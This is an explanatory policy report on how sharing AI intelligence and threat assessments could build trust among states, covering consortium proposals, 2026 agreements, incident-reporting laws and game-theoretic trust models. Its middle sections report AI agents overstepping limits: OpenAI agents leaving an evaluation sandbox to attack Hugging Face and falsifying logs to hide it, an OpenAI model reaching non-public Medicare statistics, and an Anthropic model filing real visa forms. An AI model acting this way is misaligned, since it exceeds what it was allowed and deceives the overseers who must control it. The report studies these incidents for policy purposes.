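# Sharing Intelligence and Threat Assessments in an International AI Consortium as a Way to Build Trust

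## What an AI consortium is and what intelligence sharing means

An international AI consortium is a standing group of states that cooperate on advanced artificial intelligence under agreed rules. The members may all be allies, or they may include rivals that are suspicious of each other's laboratories and data centres. Researchers have proposed several such groups since 2024. Any of them would eventually need its members to share information that governments normally keep secret, such as which models look dangerous, who is using AI to attack whom, and where someone may be building a system without disclosing it.

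Governments mostly share secrets with governments they already trust, because a secret in the wrong hands can expose the spy or satellite that produced it. But the states that most need reassurance about each other's AI programmes start with the least trust in each other. It is therefore unclear whether a promise to share intelligence about AI can make states trust each other more, or whether they must trust each other first.

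### The terms

Intelligence is information that a government has collected, often secretly, and evaluated for decision-makers. Raw intelligence is what a source or sensor delivered, before analysts interpreted it. Suppose a satellite photographs a windowless building next to a new electricity substation, and an intercepted email mentions a delivery of several thousand AI chips. The photograph and the email are raw intelligence. An analyst who compares them with shipping records and concludes that a foreign government is fitting out a secret data centre has produced intelligence. Another government has to take the analyst's word for this conclusion unless it also receives evidence such as the photograph, which would let it judge for itself but also work out how good the satellite's camera is.

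A threat assessment is a reasoned judgement of who or what could cause harm, how, how likely it is and how sure the analysts are. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a public assessment in June 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, reported its main point, that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) that could supercharge cyberattacks was months, not years, from public release. That statement includes a danger, a mechanism and a rough date, but a complete assessment also needs a probability and a level of confidence. Two intelligence services can agree on every fact and still disagree about how likely the harm is and how confident to be.

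Trust here means only one state's estimate of the probability that another prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the first state. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree not to train models above a certain size. If Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Washington prefers mutual restraint to secretly racing ahead, Beijing's trust in Washington on that question is 30 percent. Because the estimate concerns motives, a state that keeps an agreement only because inspectors would catch it cheating gives the other side little reason to think better of its intentions, even if it complies perfectly.

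Verification means checking whether a party keeps to an agreement or whether its statements are true. For example, an inspector might enter a data centre to establish whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI has no verification. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to CNBC, but no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) People outside the talks therefore have no text against which to check either side's conduct.

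A confidence-building measure is an agreed step, such as a notification or an exchange of data, that reduces uncertainty about another state's actions or intentions. It requires less of states than verification does. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, which would be a confidence-building measure if it comes into use.

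### Informing, coordinating and building trust

Arguments for intelligence sharing often conflate three effects. If British analysts discovered that a criminal group was using a stolen model to break into hospital networks, and they told Canada, Canada would learn of the threat. The two countries could also act together, for example by closing the same security hole in the same week. And Canadian officials might revise their opinion of what Britain wants from the relationship. Only the third effect, a change in what states believe about each other's intentions, counts as building trust, which is the subject of this report.

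Sharing intelligence can inform the recipient about a threat without affecting its trust in the supplier, or the reverse. A rival that passes on a warning about criminals who also threaten its own hospitals would probably do so whether its wider aims were friendly or hostile. The recipient can patch its systems, but it has learned almost nothing about those aims. If a government admits to an accident at one of its own AI laboratories that the recipient had already detected, the recipient learns nothing new about the accident but perhaps quite a lot about the government. Sharing can even lower trust, for example when the recipient finds out that the supplier held back a warning for six months.

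An alliance can point to plots and attacks it stopped because its members shared what they knew. Those successes are good evidence that sharing informs members and helps them coordinate, but weak evidence that it builds trust, since the members may have shared because they already trusted each other.

Officials sometimes try to influence beliefs about intentions directly. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the new US-China dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In the same speech, he warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. Preventing a misunderstanding is a more modest goal than trust, because two hostile states can understand each other's intentions accurately.

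### Three forms a consortium could take

What members would share, and why, depends on what the consortium is for.

One form of AI consortium is a defence coalition of allies. In the Hoover Institution essay *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) propose that the United States and its partners build one by expanding the cooperation between the American and British AI safety institutes. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The coalition's first mission would be to assess two threats: what the worst people and governments in the world could do with the most advanced models, and what could happen if developers lost control of a highly capable model whose aims differ from theirs.

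The method they describe is uncomfortable, as they admit. Under tight security, evaluators would build models designed to be capable of terrible harm, in order to learn which indicators of such work are visible from outside. Intelligence services could then look for those indicators abroad and raise the alarm if they found them. AI companies could not do this alone, because they lack governments' classified information and have no commercial reason to try. Sharing in this coalition serves common defence, and a member that spots an indicator would want to warn the rest.

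Zelikow and colleagues would keep this sensitive core small, with wider circles of cooperation around it. They advise against simply adopting the membership of the Five Eyes, which grew out of joint signals intelligence (the interception of communications) in the Second World War, but they want to draw from it "a heritage of how to grow trust across borders". On this view, trust comes partly from working together. However, the states in question were already friends when they began, so the proposal answers only the easier half of the opening question.

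The harder case is a consortium that includes rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict AI development. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation) and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, four times the limit.

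In the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the purpose of sharing is to detect cheating, and intelligence agencies would help locate chips and secret projects. They expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they want each side to be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction. The plan builds trust mainly through its timetable, which would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and reach the full agreement over several stages. Scher and colleagues grant that the political will for the agreement does not exist. A year later, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Zelikow and colleagues had already given a historical reason for doubt when they noted that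 the United States and the Soviet Union needed eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

States could also build the technology together. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes this in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). By AGI, artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the Five Eyes states and four countries that the supply of advanced chips depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, as could any state or company that bought a share and accepted the rules.

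The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the eight other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing with the project, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Since votes follow equity, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Without the founder requirement, the United States could pass major decisions with the votes of later members and no support from any other founder. Oddly, MacAskill's draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

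Members would give up training frontier models on their own. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times higher than Scher and colleagues' limit. To train a model above it, a member would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Sharing intelligence would help members oversee their joint project. The smaller partners would need to know what the majority owner was doing, since half of the computing power would be on American soil.

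MacAskill chose the Five Eyes states partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, so in his plan a record of sharing helps a state qualify for membership. But the plan also gives leaders of every founding state access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. He says these measures are there to guard against defection by the United States. This is one author's design rather than an observation of how allies behave, but it suggests that decades of shared secrets might not create enough trust when the stakes are this high.

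The draft treaty has no clause on sharing intelligence, but it badly needs one for the votes on whether an outside country is in good standing. A country's standing depends on whether it has trained large models without permission or launched cyberattacks on members, and intelligence services are the obvious source of evidence for this. Some of this roughness is to be expected. Forethought's introduction to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the work as closer to work in progress than the organisation's usual publications, and as part of a line of research it does not currently plan to pursue.

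### What exists at the end of 2026

As of late November 2026, no publicly known consortium legally or otherwise bound its members to share intelligence about AI. This finding is based on announced partnerships and declarations, so it cannot rule out a secret arrangement. It also does not cover what information regulators may have to exchange under the Council of Europe's AI convention or the European Union's AI Act.

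The nearest existing example is an agreement between two close allies, Britain and Canada. They announced it on 13 October 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes a strengthened focus on sharing information about frontier AI risks and capabilities. In the fuller text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Great Britain*, the two governments promise regular exchanges on those subjects and better arrangements for sharing, including "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They set no deadline and no consequence for failing to share. The channels for sensitive material also long predate concerns about frontier AI, so in this case the two governments clearly trusted each other before they made the agreement.

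Other texts from the same autumn are looser or concern something else. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, Britain and Norway committed only to "explore" collaboration in several areas, including exchanging knowledge of what advanced AI systems can do and what risks they carry. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Six governments and ten AI companies backed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised early warnings, and the signatories agreed to disclose the capabilities and risks of frontier models. This could become a useful flow of information, but it consists of developers reporting on their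 own products, not governments pooling what they have secretly learned about others. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

The United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November on protecting AI supply chains. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes the signatories' concern about theft and illicit transfer to hostile actors, and News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists planned working groups, including one on security. Members could hardly guard against theft for long without comparing their intelligence services' findings, but neither report mentions a duty to compare them.

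The two leading AI powers have put less in writing. After returning from a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced on 20 November that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

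## What members would share and who holds the information

The United States and China have to agree on what an AI incident is before they can warn each other about one. A shared definition is about the least sensitive thing consortium members could exchange, and secret intelligence on another country's AI projects is the most sensitive. Accident notices, test results, forecasts and reports of attacks fall somewhere between. Much of this information belongs to companies, so a government may promise to share information it does not have.

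### From definitions to secrets

Standards bodies and AI security institutes write most incident definitions and test standards. A leak of these does no harm, because they are usually published anyway. Two countries that use the same definition can count the same kinds of events and compare their totals. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), a joint document by the American standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), contains one candidate definition. It covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and these actions compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. A near-miss is an event that presented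 a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. Neither the model nor the department's systems had been compromised, so a count of conventional cyberattacks would probably miss the episode. The American definition, by contrast, can miss attacks. If a criminal tricks an agent into breaking into a bank, the three agencies treat the agent as following instructions, so the trick does not make the break-in a control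 incident. A consortium concerned with both attacks and accidents would need a second definition.

Incident notices describe particular events. The developer usually has to write the first notice because it has the agent's logs. Another government can use the notice to search its own networks for similar traces and close the same gap. But a more useful notice can also do more harm to the company that wrote it. Hoefer points out that a candid notice describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, and that these details would be as valuable to a prosecutor as to a safety engineer. They would also be valuable to hackers if the gap were still open.

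Developers, AI security institutes and independent testers all produce evaluation results, but a score alone is of little use to another government. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the AI safety institute within Canada's innovation department, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. On similar questions, the evaluators should expect it to score between 74 and 89 percent, so a second model that scored 87 may be no better. The recipient also needs to know which version the evaluators tested, what settings they used and how they marked the answers. A government with all of this information could decide whether to allow the model in its hospitals, or could warn the people who defend its power grid. If the information leaked, it could show thieves which model is most worth stealing and show competitors which line of research is succeeding.

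The Canadian institute would give the public enough detail to understand the result, trusted governments more detail under controls, and the developer the vulnerabilities themselves so that it could fix them. Even among governments, the institute would share the most dangerous material, such as question sets about making weapons, only with vetted recipients that needed it.

Capability forecasts are judgements about models that may not exist yet. Laboratories are best placed to make them because they can see their own unfinished models, though institutes and intelligence analysts make them too. In June, for example, the Five Eyes publicly warned that dangerous cyber capabilities were months from release. A government that receives such a forecast early can press software makers to fix weaknesses before the model comes out. However, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr,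 2025) notes that an estimate of how far a model could help with a particular misuse may give a malicious actor who sees it a reason to go after that model.

Reports of hostile use or model theft usually have to combine what a company knows with what a government knows. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, writes that companies can see suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and their models' answers. Intelligence agencies know more about how hostile groups and states try to acquire weapons, but they classify most of what they know. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a national centre where company and government staff with security clearances would combine this information. An ally that received a combined report could look for the same group on its own territory or prepare for attacks that use a stolen model. If the report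 leaked, the attackers would learn that somebody had noticed them, and other thieves might learn how to break into the company.

A less sensitive version of such reporting already exists. The Paris Peace Forum, a French nonprofit, has started a network of companies, researchers and civil society groups to pool evidence on AI cyber threats, according to CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats*. The network's regularly updated resource for defenders will focus more on attackers' capabilities and forms of misuse than on isolated incidents. This focus makes sharing easier, since a general account of what attackers can do need not identify a victim or a suspect.

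Secret intelligence on foreign AI projects comes from governments' own spies, satellites and intercepts. It might concern the outward signs of a dangerous project, as in Zelikow and colleagues' coalition, or the location of undeclared chips, as in Scher and colleagues' agreement. A recipient could direct inspectors to the site, tighten export controls or confront the government concerned. A leak would expose the people, devices and techniques that produced the intelligence. The target could then move its chips or arrest the informant, and the government that supplied the intelligence might be unable to monitor the project for years. A consortium of allies would be sharing intelligence about outsiders, but if rivals also belong, the government whose project is under suspicion may be one of the recipients.

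### Thurnherr's two questions

Thurnherr wrote for the British and American institutes, which had to decide what to tell eight partners. Her procedure starts with an item that, if shared, would help the partners agree, build trust or add to their capacity. The institutes then ask whether the item includes sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks, including misuse. Each answer can be no, unclear or yes.

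If both answers are no, the item is a "No Brainer", and the institutes should share it by default. If either answer is yes, it is "High Trust" information, which they should withhold from the wider group for now but might still share with a particular ally. Any other pair of answers puts the item in a "Gray Area", where the institutes decide case by case according to domestic priorities. The procedure is cautious, since five of the nine possible pairs of answers lead to withholding, three to a case-by-case decision and only one to sharing by default.

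Incident definitions and test standards are No Brainers, while capability forecasts and risk estimates are in the Gray Area. An institute's pre-release test results are High Trust until the model is released, because a leak could help the developer's competitors and lead the developer to stop cooperating with the institute. After the release, they move to the Gray Area. Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies are High Trust because they could show thieves where the companies are vulnerable, although Thurnherr says vaguer versions might be suitable for sharing.

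Thurnherr's placements do not always follow from her rule. She puts detailed evaluation methods in the Gray Area while acknowledging that a leak could help malicious actors draw dangerous capabilities out of a model. The answer to her second question therefore seems to be yes, which should make these methods High Trust. She was presumably weighing how likely and how severe the harm would be, but her questions don't cover either. She does say that her categories are too broad and that future work should split them.

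A bigger problem is that the benefit of sharing counts only at the start of the procedure. Once an item has passed as useful, a warning that could prevent a disaster gets the same treatment as a mildly interesting research note. A detailed report that thieves had stolen a frontier model would be High Trust, so the wider group would not get it by default, even though every partner might be about to face attacks with that model. Thurnherr also thinks a commitment to share reports of company cyber incidents could establish a higher level of trust. If she is right, the institutes would be withholding some of the information that could build the most trust.

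### What the institutes have agreed to share

The eight partners belonged to what was then the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members in July 2026, and China is not among them.

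The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) commits members only loosely to sharing information. They "plan" to share their most relevant research and to give other countries information and technical tools, and their work on testing may include sharing results from domestic evaluations. All of these undertakings carry the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could keep every result to itself without breaking its word.

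Apart from joint tests of models, the clearest product so far is a guide to good practice for independent evaluators, which the members finished in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It covers topics such as choosing a benchmark and making results comparable. The guide is a No Brainer in Thurnherr's scheme, and writing it required little trust. Some members have also made separate arrangements with each other. ISED's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) describes an agreement between the two countries' institutes to exchange information on AI risks, methods, tools and evaluations.

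Even a close ally can lose access to unreleased models. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reports that the Trump administration asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then dropped the request. The story came from one British newspaper, the Telegraph, and neither the companies nor Trump's spokespeople immediately answered Reuters' questions. If the story is accurate, one of the world's most experienced institutes depended on Washington's permission and the companies' goodwill for its most valuable information.

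### What companies know and must report

CyberScoop notes that commercial AI companies control much of the access to frontier models and have much of the expertise about them, and that federal agencies have at times seemed to rely too heavily on the companies' explanations. Companies have reasons to share little. Thurnherr warns that a company may stop confiding in an institute that passes on its secrets, unless the law requires it to share information. Hersman adds that export-control laws restrict sharing information that could help spread weapons. A laboratory that discovers its model can help build a weapon may break the law by telling the wrong person, so saying nothing is safer.

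The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make some reports compulsory. The EU's AI Act gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models a general duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice specifies the deadlines. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Route to foreign governments |
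|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious cybersecurity breach | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm, and 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Permitted where necessary, if the other country has a confidentiality arrangement |
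| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control or theft of model weights that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | None in the law, which allows the office to inform state bodies and the federal government |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident, on a definition close to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Apparently none |

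The European route is the most useful for a consortium, though the Commission is allowed, not required, to inform outsiders. A report that a company filed in California would reach an ally only if the state passed it to Washington and Washington passed it on, and neither is obliged to do so. The definitions also leave out a lot. Under SB 53, an agent that escapes its developer's control counts if somebody dies or is injured. An agent that deceives its developer to get round its controls can count without any injury, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Read literally, the law would probably not require a report to California if an agent entered a foreign ministry's network, read the files and left.

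The US government began building its own reporting system in October 2026. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force regards disclosure as a national security obligation for AI companies, according to an Axios report relayed in Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). The task force specified no penalties. Its head, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence. In a 17 October interview covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he described the reporting process as something still to be developed. The task force was created on 4 October and has 120 days, until early February 2027, to give Trump its recommendations.

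The voluntary practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA are more specific about recipients. They ask companies to share details of control incidents and near-misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The NSA is the American partner in the Five Eyes' signals intelligence work, so a company's report would reach an agency that already has secure channels to four allied governments. The guidance does not commit the NSA to sharing the reports through those channels.

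Companies also share information with one another. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. The forum announced in March 2025 that its member companies had agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Hersman thinks such bodies can bridge gaps and alert the authorities, but they lack the legal authority and secure computers to handle classified material. Competitors that pool information also risk breaking antitrust law. Since the exchange is private, a government outside the United States would learn only what a company chose to tell it.

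In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), 420 scientists call for an international body to record containment failures, in which a model gets out of the environment where its developer meant to keep it. Companies would have to report these incidents to the body, which would eventually make them public, though the letter does not specify how soon. Every member of a consortium would then get the same account without having to rely on the developer's home government.

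### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents built on OpenAI models attacked it between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune. An independent investigation published on 26 August by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. VOA, citing Reuters, adds that the agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity.

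For the first few days, only the victim, Hugging Face, could have warned another government. From 16 July, officials in London or Canberra could read that an intruder had entered Hugging Face and ask whether their own agencies used its services, but they could not have known that the intruder was a group of AI agents from a leading laboratory. OpenAI could have told them that from 20 July, directly or through the US government.

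Governments could have acted on a short warning that week. It only needed to state that agents from a particular company had left their test environment, that the company did not know everything they had touched, and that governments should check their public websites for unexplained access. The warning required no espionage or satellite surveillance, and the company could have left out how the agents got in. The investigations published by late August gave governments far more detail, but a government that waited for them would have lost five weeks.

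Although nobody in Australia knew it, those weeks mattered to the country because an OpenAI agent had already been inside one of its government systems a month before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public Medicare statistics during an evaluation. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the model gained access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company says its model reached no personal health records.

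Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies largely on the Guardian's reporting, gives the dates. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review earlier training and evaluation runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. The agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence service, on 15 September, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Earlier in September, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

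Roughly 58 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI noticed anything. No duty to report could have shortened this part of the delay, because only OpenAI's monitors and Services Australia's security staff might have spotted the access. Slow detection seems to be common. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, mentions that a false tip sent by an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The same piece says Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

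OpenAI spent the remaining 26 days or so investigating because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account. A deadline would have helped. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of discovery, as New York's law will require for incidents it covers, the notice would have arrived around 18 August, some three weeks earlier. California's 15-day deadline would have brought it forward by less than a fortnight. When Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, he said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information".

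The United States could have told Australia in mid-August, but only if OpenAI had first told the United States. Australia's other partners would have waited longer. Even if the Australian Signals Directorate had told the rest of the Five Eyes on the day it heard, they would not have known to check their own statistics portals until 15 September. Four days of that delay occurred within the Australian government, after Services Australia had read the email. For faster warnings, a consortium would need every member to name an office that receives them at any hour, which would cost less than most of the other things it would need.

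Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed with OpenAI. His complaint was against a company, and it might have been much more serious if the American government had known in August and kept quiet. Once companies have to report such incidents to that government, it will more often know about an ally's breach before the ally does. A domestic reporting law therefore gives a state more information to share, but also more chances to let its partners down by withholding it.

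The same question will arise between rivals if the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September comes into use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. If an American agent entered a Chinese health ministry's portal and took only statistics, as OpenAI's did in Australia, Washington would have to tell Beijing under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's.

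## How sharing information can change trust between states

If Washington told Beijing that an American agent had taken statistics from a Chinese health ministry's portal, the notice would be evidence of goodwill only if a hostile American government would be less likely to send it than a friendly one.

### The security dilemma and Kydd's answer

Two states that only want to be safe can still end up in a race. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this security dilemma in 1978, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make the other less safe. For example, the United States might build a guarded data centre to train models that find flaws in American software before attackers do. The same models could find flaws in Chinese software, and China cannot tell from outside which use the United States intends. China therefore builds its own data centre, which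 the United States takes as a sign of hostility. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, note that the spiral depends on uncertainty, since two states that knew each other to be peaceful could cooperate without fear.

Offensive realists think this uncertainty is permanent. They hold that states must assume the worst because no higher authority protects them. In their view, any friendly gesture that is safe enough for a frightened state to make is also easy enough for a hostile state to fake.

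Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, disagrees. He shows mathematically that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In his model, a trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner, and an untrustworthy state prefers the opposite. Each state knows its own type but must rely on its level of trust to judge the other's.

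Yoder and Haynes illustrate the model with simple payoffs. A cooperative state gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting its partner, 0 if both refuse to cooperate and −1 if its partner exploits it. An exploitative state instead gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting its partner. If a cooperative state had only one chance to cooperate, these payoffs imply that it should do so when its trust is at least 0.50. With trust *t*, cooperating is worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*) on average and refusing is worth *t*, and these are equal when *t* is 0.50. Two cooperative states whose trust in each other is 0.40 would therefore both refuse, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

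Kydd's solution is for the states to deal with each other first over something less important. Both types lose equally if a partner exploits them, but only the exploitative type gives up a gain when it cooperates. So there is always a size of first deal that a cooperative state will risk and an exploitative state will not. The less the states trust each other, the smaller this deal has to be. But if it is too small, an exploitative state will cooperate on it to cheat on the bigger deal that follows.

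Sharing information can build trust when it is a costly signal, meaning an act that a state with hostile aims would be less willing to perform than a state with cooperative aims. A large loss to the supplier is not enough, because the loss must be greater for a hostile state than for a friendly one. When a state shares a satellite photograph that reveals the quality of its camera, it loses about as much whether it is friendly or hostile. But a hostile government that reports a flaw in the software running the recipient's power grid gives up a weapon, while a friendly government loses little because it never meant to use the flaw.

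### How far one item should move a belief

Suppose a government believes its partner is cooperative with probability 0.40. It thinks cooperative states would share a particular item with probability 0.8, even though sharing it would hurt their own interests, and exploitative states would do so with probability 0.3. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

Among 100 such partners, 40 would be cooperative and 60 exploitative. Of these, 32 cooperative partners (80 percent) and 18 exploitative ones (30 percent) would share the item. Since 32 of the 50 partners that share are cooperative, a government that receives the item should raise its trust to 32/50, or 0.64. Only 8 of the 50 partners that refuse are cooperative, so a refusal should lower its trust to 8/50, or 0.16.

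Now take a cheap item, such as a definition of an AI incident, which nearly everyone would share.

| Item | Cooperative states share with probability | Exploitative states share with probability | Trust after sharing | Trust after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Cheap | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, sharing the high-sacrifice item raises trust above 0.50, the level at which a cooperative state should cooperate, while sharing the low-sacrifice item barely changes it. A state would have to share about 17 low-sacrifice items to raise trust as much as one high-sacrifice item does. Even this estimate overstates the effect of low-sacrifice items, because it treats each one as independent evidence, when a state pretending to be friendly will usually share all of them.

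Sharing the item that is easy to give up, on the other hand, adds only 1 point of trust, while refusing to share it lowers trust by 9. In routine exchanges between governments, a member will therefore get almost no credit for sending a report that everyone else sends, but it will look suspicious if it doesn't.

In the costly case, half of the partners share and half refuse, so the average of 0.64 and 0.16 is 0.40, the same probability the government started with. The average stays the same for any item if the government's probabilities are right. An exchange helps governments find out whom to trust, but they cannot expect it to raise trust on average. It will raise trust only between states that are more cooperative than their partners had thought. If the members of a consortium of rivals want to exploit each other, honest exchange will tend to reveal this.

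If a consortium punishes members that fail to share, more of the exploitative states will share to avoid the punishment. Sharing an item that is hard to give up then becomes weaker evidence that a state is trustworthy, more like sharing the item in the table that is easy to give up.

Sharing harmless information reveals little about a government's intentions, because an exploitative government could share it too without giving anything up. This is a problem for some proposals to build trust. Thurnherr expects several of the items she calls "No Brainers", including incident definitions, to build trust by showing that the British and American institutes take their responsibility seriously. Sharing these items may well persuade partners that the institutes are competent, but it would tell them little about intentions.

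Small steps may still be worth taking. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) argue that such measures can start small and grow into formal rules, which is useful when trust is low. In *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, Byman (2025) recommends that the United States share more in low-risk areas such as climate security, to develop procedures and trust for riskier cooperation. Kydd's model supports sharing only some information at first, but trust will not rise much until the two sides share information that is risky to reveal. Until then, the main benefit is that they have tested their channels.

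### Exchange that continues for years

Members of a consortium would exchange information many times, so even a selfish state has a reason to share now if it expects future exchanges. Let *c* be what a state loses by sharing in each round and *b* what it gains by receiving. The discount factor *d* is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one, so if *d* is 0.9, the state values a benefit in the next round at 90 percent of the same benefit now.

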